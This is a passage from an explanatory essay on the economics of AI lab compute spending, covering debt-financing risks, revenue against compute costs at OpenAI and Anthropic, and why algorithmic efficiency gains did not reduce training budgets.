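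Borrowing extends the risk to lenders. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank described AI financing as increasingly complex and circular. It considered what would happen to lenders and shareholders if the expected profits did not arrive, but did not assess whether any lab had trained too much in 2025.

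Better algorithms are another reason to limit spending, since a competitor that waits a year may be able to match a leading model for a fraction of its cost. A lab that spends heavily to be first may keep its lead for only a few months, as OpenAI did with o1. Labs also waste money through poor planning, as happened with Gopher and xAI's underused chips.

Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its research and development costs in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill was about six times its revenue in 2024 but little more than half its revenue in the first half of 2026. Rental prices for compute rose in early 2026, when they should have fallen if labs and cloud companies had built far too much in 2025. Anthropic also took over capacity that xAI could not use well. But a chip shortage is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the customers bidding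 for chips were spending money from suppliers.

Rapid growth in sales also does not show that the last billion dollars of research was worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic both made large operating losses in 2025, and neither company's accounts separate the revenue that new research produced from what existing models would have earned without it. The computing that labs used in 2025 looks easier to justify than the contracts they signed for later years. The labs or their customers used most of the 2025 capacity, whereas Anthropic must pay for most of the computing in its later contracts even if it doesn't need it.

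### Why better algorithms did not shrink budgets

As algorithms improved, a lab could have repeated last year's model on a smaller budget. Labs wanted better models, but greater efficiency doesn't obviously justify spending more on those either. Suppose a model's value rises in direct proportion as its loss falls. The lab keeps buying compute until another dollar would lower the loss by too little to pay for itself. An algorithm that triples what each operation achieves moves the lab further along a flattening curve, where extra compute lowers the loss by less. Under the corrected scaling law, the most profitable budget would then fall by about 15%.

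Spending rises only if small improvements in loss become worth more as models get better, or if lower costs attract many more users. A small improvement can be worth more if it takes a model past a threshold, such as being able to finish a programming job without help. How much lower costs increase use depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If the computing cost of each task falls to a third of what it was and customers ask for five times as many tasks, total spending on inference rises by two-thirds. With more users, the lab can also spread the cost of training more widely.

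Competition also discourages labs from using efficiency gains to cut spending. Every lab can soon use a published improvement such as mixture of experts, so a lab that uses it only to save money can expect to fall behind one that keeps its budget and trains a stronger model. Finding these improvements takes compute too, which is partly why OpenAI's research spending rose in 2025 even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

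Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra's forecast was close on how fast willingness to spend would grow but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming gains of about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. If labs had used those extra gains mainly to save money, their spending should have been well below Cotra's projection, but it was not. This is only a rough check, because it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of investors' growing enthusiasm, which cheaper and more capable models helped to create.
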